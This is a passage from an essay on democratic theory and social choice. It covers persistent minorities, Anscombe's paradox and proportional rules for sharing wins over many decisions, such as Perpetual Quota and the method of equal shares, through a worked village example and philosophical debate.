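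Later studies looked beyond the United States. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that decisions in Germany from 1980 to 2013 matched the wishes of higher occupational groups better than those of lower ones. Wouter Schakel found a similar bias towards high incomes in the Netherlands. These results matter because private campaign money plays a much smaller part in both countries than in the United States. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell summed up their 2024 comparison of many countries in its title, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*.

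A match between policy and a group's opinion doesn't show how the group got its way. Politicians tend to be better off than their voters and may share the outlook of the affluent, who would then be lucky in Barry's sense. The same problem arises in research on institutions. In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) compared what the European Parliament wanted from EU laws with what it got. They had to use models of the bargaining to separate the Parliament's influence from its luck in wanting what other institutions wanted.

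Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether a group had representatives. Success is measured from outcomes, and decisiveness from the voting rule and how everyone else votes. The forty villagers would win the same seven issues whether a councillor argued their case at every meeting or nobody mentioned them all year.

What is best for outcomes may also be bad for representation. In *One Man, One Vote*, Pancs and Sharma (2023) ask whether districts should have equal populations. They compare voters who care only about the policy a legislature adopts with voters who care only about how close their own representative's views are to theirs. If a well-meaning official draws the map, requiring equal populations does not hurt voters who care about policy. Voters who care about their representative may be no better off with a hundred equal districts than with ten whose sizes the official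 could choose freely, because equal sizes can force people with different views to share a representative.

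## Sharing out wins over many decisions

The forty villagers won seven issues out of ten because the sixty happened to agree with them on those seven. Suppose instead that the two blocs disagree on all ten. If the village takes a majority vote on each issue, the sixty win every time. The same will happen next year, because the forty are a persistent minority, a group that loses nearly every vote to a stable majority. Some theorists think that even if the forty have councillors who argue well for them, they should still get their way on about four of the ten issues.

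*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) describes five friends who eat out together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Eating French food three weeks in five seems fairer than eating it every week. But sharing out wins fulfils fewer wishes overall. When the sixty villagers win all ten issues, 60 × 10 = 600 of the villagers' 1,000 individual wishes come true. A split of six to four fulfils 60 × 6 + 40 × 4 = 520, and on four issues the option that forty people want defeats the one that sixty want.

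### Anscombe's paradox

People can lose most votes without belonging to a persistent minority. Elizabeth Anscombe showed in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976) that this can even happen to most voters at once. In the earlier example with five voters and three issues, the majority got its way on every issue, but three of the five voters won only one issue each. Plus Magazine gives a similar example of a household vote. Ali, Bob and Carla each want a different two of three proposals, and two other people want none. Each proposal fails by three votes to two, so Ali, Bob and Carla each lose on two of the three issues. If the five voted on the three proposals as a single package, it would pass by three votes to two.

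The paradox can occur only when votes are fairly close on average. More than half the voters must each lose on more than half the issues, so more than a quarter of all the votes cast must be on the losing side. It therefore can't occur if winning majorities average three quarters or more. In the example, they average 60%.

Sharing out wins doesn't help here. Any two of Ali, Bob and Carla agree on only one issue, and all three agree on none, so they have no decision they could claim as a group. Thiele's rule, applied to decisions instead of council members, also rejects all three proposals. The forty villagers, by contrast, want the same ten things.

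### Guarantees for individuals and for groups

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) treats a set of decisions as something to divide fairly, like an inheritance. Suppose Alice wants Italian food and Bob wants Indian, so one of them will be unhappy with dinner. If they also see a film, the one who gave way on the restaurant can choose the film. A person's proportional share is 1/*n* of the value she would get if she decided everything herself, where *n* is the number of people.

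No rule can always give everybody this share, since a single dinner may leave somebody with nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore ask that each person would reach her share if one decision changed in her favour. Letting people take turns to decide meets this condition, but can miss compromises. Suppose two people face two issues, and on each issue each person has a favourite option worth 1 to her and 0 to the other, while a compromise is worth 2/3 to both. Taking turns gives each person 1 in total, but compromising on both issues gives each 4/3. Choosing the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's totals meets the condition without missing such compromises. In the village, if the sixty win *x* issues, the product is *x*⁶⁰ × (10 − *x*)⁴⁰, which is largest when *x* is 6.

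The condition itself requires much less than that. With a hundred villagers, each person's share is a hundredth of ten issues, or a tenth of one issue. Changing any one decision would give a member of the forty more than this, so the condition is met even if the forty lose all ten decisions.

A guarantee that helps the forty has to depend on the size of the group. Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, provide one for yes-or-no issues. Under Thiele's rule or the method of equal shares, every group has a member who likes more than

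(*m*/2) × (group's share of the voters) − 1

of the *m* decisions. For the forty this is 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, so somebody among them likes at least two decisions. The promise covers groups whose members disagree with one another, which matters because groups that vote alike on many issues seem to be rare in practice. It is also why the formula halves the number of issues. If the village split evenly into two opposed halves, a fair rule would give each half five wins, so no rule could promise anyone in the group of all hundred villagers more than five.

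In these models, people state their views on every issue in advance, whereas in Lackner's, issues arrive one at a time and nobody knows what will come next. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) reports a proof by Lackner and Jan Maly that no rule is proportional if it weights people only by how often they have lost. Suppose ten friends vote on a cuisine for each dinner. Six always want one cuisine, three want another and one wants a third, and each person's vote counts for one plus the number of times she has lost. The friend who is alone in her choice should get one dinner in ten but will never get any, because each larger group's total weight grows faster than hers.

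One of the rules that Lackner recommends, Perpetual Quota, gives each voter a quota. With every decision, her quota rises by the largest share of voters who approve any one of the options she approves, which is 0.4 for each of the forty. The weight of her vote is then her quota minus the number of past decisions she liked, or zero if that is negative. In simulations with 20 voters and 20 decisions, this rule was among the best at giving people their quota and at equalising influence.

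Not everybody can always get their quota, however. Suppose 1,024 voters face ten yes-or-no issues, and each holds a different one of the 1,024 possible combinations of views. On each issue, half the electorate agrees with any given voter, so her quota is five wins. But whatever the electorate decides, the voter who holds the opposite view on every issue will lose all ten times.

### Equal shares on ten issues

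Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, adapt the method of equal shares to a series of decisions. The rule uses imaginary money and needs to know the number of issues in advance, but not what people will want. In the village it works like this:

1. Each of the hundred villagers starts with 1 unit. Ten decisions share the 100 units, so each decision costs 10.
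2. On the first issue, the sixty can buy their option for 1/6 each, while the forty would have to pay 1/4 each for theirs. The rule picks the option that costs its supporters less per head, so the sixty win and pay.
3. The same happens on the next five issues, after which the sixty have no money left.
4. On the seventh issue the forty still have 1 unit each. They pay 1/4 each and win, and do so again on the last three.

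Perpetual Quota also splits the issues six to four, but in a different order. The table shows which bloc wins each issue, with ties going to the bloc of sixty.

| Issue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Perpetual Quota | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Under equal shares, the forty do not win until the seventh issue, which is a serious drawback if the early decisions matter most.

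Chandak and colleagues prove that if a group agrees on every issue and is large enough to pay for *j* decisions, at least one member likes *j* or more of the decisions made. The forty have 40 units, so *j* is 4. Suppose instead that each of them liked at most three. The rule can't stop while the group has 10 units left and an issue is undecided, because the group could buy its own option on that issue. So some member has spent more than 3/4 on at most three decisions, and paid more than 1/4 for one of them. Just before the first such payment, all forty had at least 1/4 each and could have bought their shared option at that price. The rule always picks the cheapest option, so it would not have made the more expensive purchase.

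The guarantee is weaker for groups that agree only some of the time. Suppose seventy villagers always vote together, and the other thirty agree with one another on the first seven issues. The last three issues are names for new streets, and each of the thirty has a different favourite. The seventy win the first seven issues and run out of money. The thirty still have their money, but none of them can pay the 10 units for a street name alone, so the rule stops. The usual ways of settling the last three issues also give those to the seventy, who therefore win all ten.

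A stronger condition bases a group's claim on the number of issues its members agree about. If thirty people out of a hundred agree on seven of ten issues, they can claim 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 decisions, which rounds down to two. Thiele's rule always meets this condition, but it needs everybody's ballots on all the issues at the start. No rule that decides issues as they arrive can always meet it. Phragmén's method, which doesn't need the ballots for later issues, guarantees this group two decisions that at least one member likes, though it may not be the same member both times.

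A decision on one issue may also limit the choices on another, as when building a library rules out a new school roof. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) gives a guarantee for a version of Thiele's rule that improves an outcome step by step. If each decision can fix at most one other, the number of decisions guaranteed to forty villagers who agree on all ten issues falls from four to fewer than two.

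Chandak and colleagues suggest uses where sharing already seems natural. A university department in which a fifth of the staff work on one topic might hire someone in that field at least once every five years. Parties in a coalition government could draw up a joint programme this way. In an experiment, the researchers trained a separate model on each country's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars and had the models vote. Where the models' preferences differed, proportional rules spread satisfaction far more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) considers groups that agree on one scoring formula and apply it to every later case. This greatly reduces the amount of voting, but people who lose on one case can't win on another in return unless the formula allows for it.

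### Whether persistent losers have a complaint

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democracy has authority because it publicly treats people as equals. People's judgements about the common good tend to favour their own interests, so everyone needs a say to correct for the biases of others. People also need to live in a society that makes sense to them. A persistent minority can neither correct for the majority's biases nor live in such a society, even if the majority means well, because the majority's idea of good treatment always prevails. Christiano concludes that majority decisions have less authority over such a group.

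Arash Abizadeh goes further and claims that members of a persistent minority have less power as individuals, whereas Barry holds that people who always lose are merely unlucky. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) and a companion article, Abizadeh argues that a person gains power from being among others disposed to act as she does, even if she has no control over them. Equal votes then give people unequal power, so political equality can require unequal procedures, such as a federal system that gives small regions extra weight.

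In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) test this with a case in which 2,000,001 white voters support white supremacy in every referendum and 1,000,000 black voters oppose it. If any one voter, white or black, switched sides, the white majority would still win. Abizadeh's claim seems to require supposing that if a white voter had voted differently, the social forces that shaped his vote would have moved all the other white voters too. They compare the white voter to a man who prays for rain only when the newspaper forecasts it. If he had not prayed, it would have been because the forecast was dry, but he has no power over the weather.

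The argument seems right about individuals, but it doesn't remove the minority's complaint. White voters as a group decide every referendum, and black voters suffer under the result even if no individual white voter has more power than an individual black voter.

Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, proposes frequent referendums instead of special protections, arguing that people belong to many groups at once, so no group defined by identity will always be in the minority. This is a good answer where issues divide people in different ways, but not always being in the minority is a low standard. The forty who agreed with the sixty on seven issues met it, yet they lost every issue on which the blocs disagreed.

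### A single question with two answers

If the village votes only on the bypass, there is nothing to share. Proponents of sharing can reply that few groups make only one decision, and that the losers on the bypass can have priority on the next issue. The question can also often have more than two answers, such as a shorter route or a tunnel.

A lottery could give a 40% minority a 40% chance of getting its way on any single question. Over ten questions the minority would win four on average, but it would have a one in six chance of winning two or fewer. In Lackner's simulations, a rule that let randomly ordered voters narrow the options did worse than most rules that kept track of past decisions. Later wins may not make up for losing on a question such as whether a region should become independent. Federalism can help in such cases by letting a minority decide matters in its own territory,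 but only if its members live close together.

### Demands that should lose

A proportional rule shares out wins according to how many supporters each side has, regardless of what they want. Over many referendums on white supremacy, it would let the white majority win two times out of three, although they should never win. Lackner says in a footnote that favouring minorities may be wrong in high-stakes politics, particularly where extremist opinions would harm society.

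Abizadeh accepts that outnumbered libertarians or Bolsheviks deserve no compensation. On this account, a minority is persistent only if social structures such as language, race or class produce it. Ingham and Kolodny object that, in their example, party discipline can make Bolsheviks vote as predictably as members of a racial group, so if being outnumbered reduces a person's power, it should do so in both cases.

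A better reply is to settle basic rights separately and share out only decisions where either side's wish would be acceptable if the majority held it. Dinners, hiring and summer events qualify. But somebody must decide which questions do, and if the sixty decide, they can leave out whatever the forty care about most. *When Should the Majority Rule?* points out that limits on majorities protect very different things, from individual rights to the interests of armies and monarchies. We can't tell from a group's size which kind of protection it is asking for.

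### Large, small and invented issues

The village might vote on the bypass as one issue and on the colours of four benches as four more. The sixty could then decide the bypass, leave the benches to the forty and claim to have shared fairly.

One remedy is to let people say how much each issue matters to them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, there are two people and eight issues. The first person cares equally about all eight, and the second cares about only four. If the second person decides those four and the first decides the rest, the first gets half of what she wants and the second gets everything. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) develops proportional guarantees for people who value decisions by different amounts. People may exaggerate how much an issue matters to them. The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes discourage this by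 giving each person a limited stock of votes to save for the issues she cares about most, so using more votes on one issue leaves fewer for the others. A minority must then guess when the majority will be saving its votes.

Padding the agenda can do more damage. Suppose the village's ten disputed issues come first, followed by ten routine motions that everybody supports. Under equal shares, each of the twenty decisions costs 5 units. The sixty now pay only 1/12 each for a disputed issue, so they can afford all ten. The forty spend most of their money on the routine motions. They lose every dispute, yet they like ten of the twenty decisions, which is more than the eight the rule guarantees.

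Perpetual Quota avoids this because a unanimous decision adds one to everybody's quota and one to everybody's count of wins. Lackner required a fair rule to resist such padding. This requirement doesn't stop the sixty from splitting a small dispute into several, or from proposing things they don't want in order to lose on them.

Voters can also cheat. On the village's first issue, one of the sixty could pretend to side with the forty. The other fifty-nine would still win, and she would keep her sixth of a unit for later. But if eleven of them did this, their option would lose 51 to 49. Lackner thinks this temptation exists in any system that gives people credit for past losses, though it is weaker under Perpetual Quota when an option has strong support.
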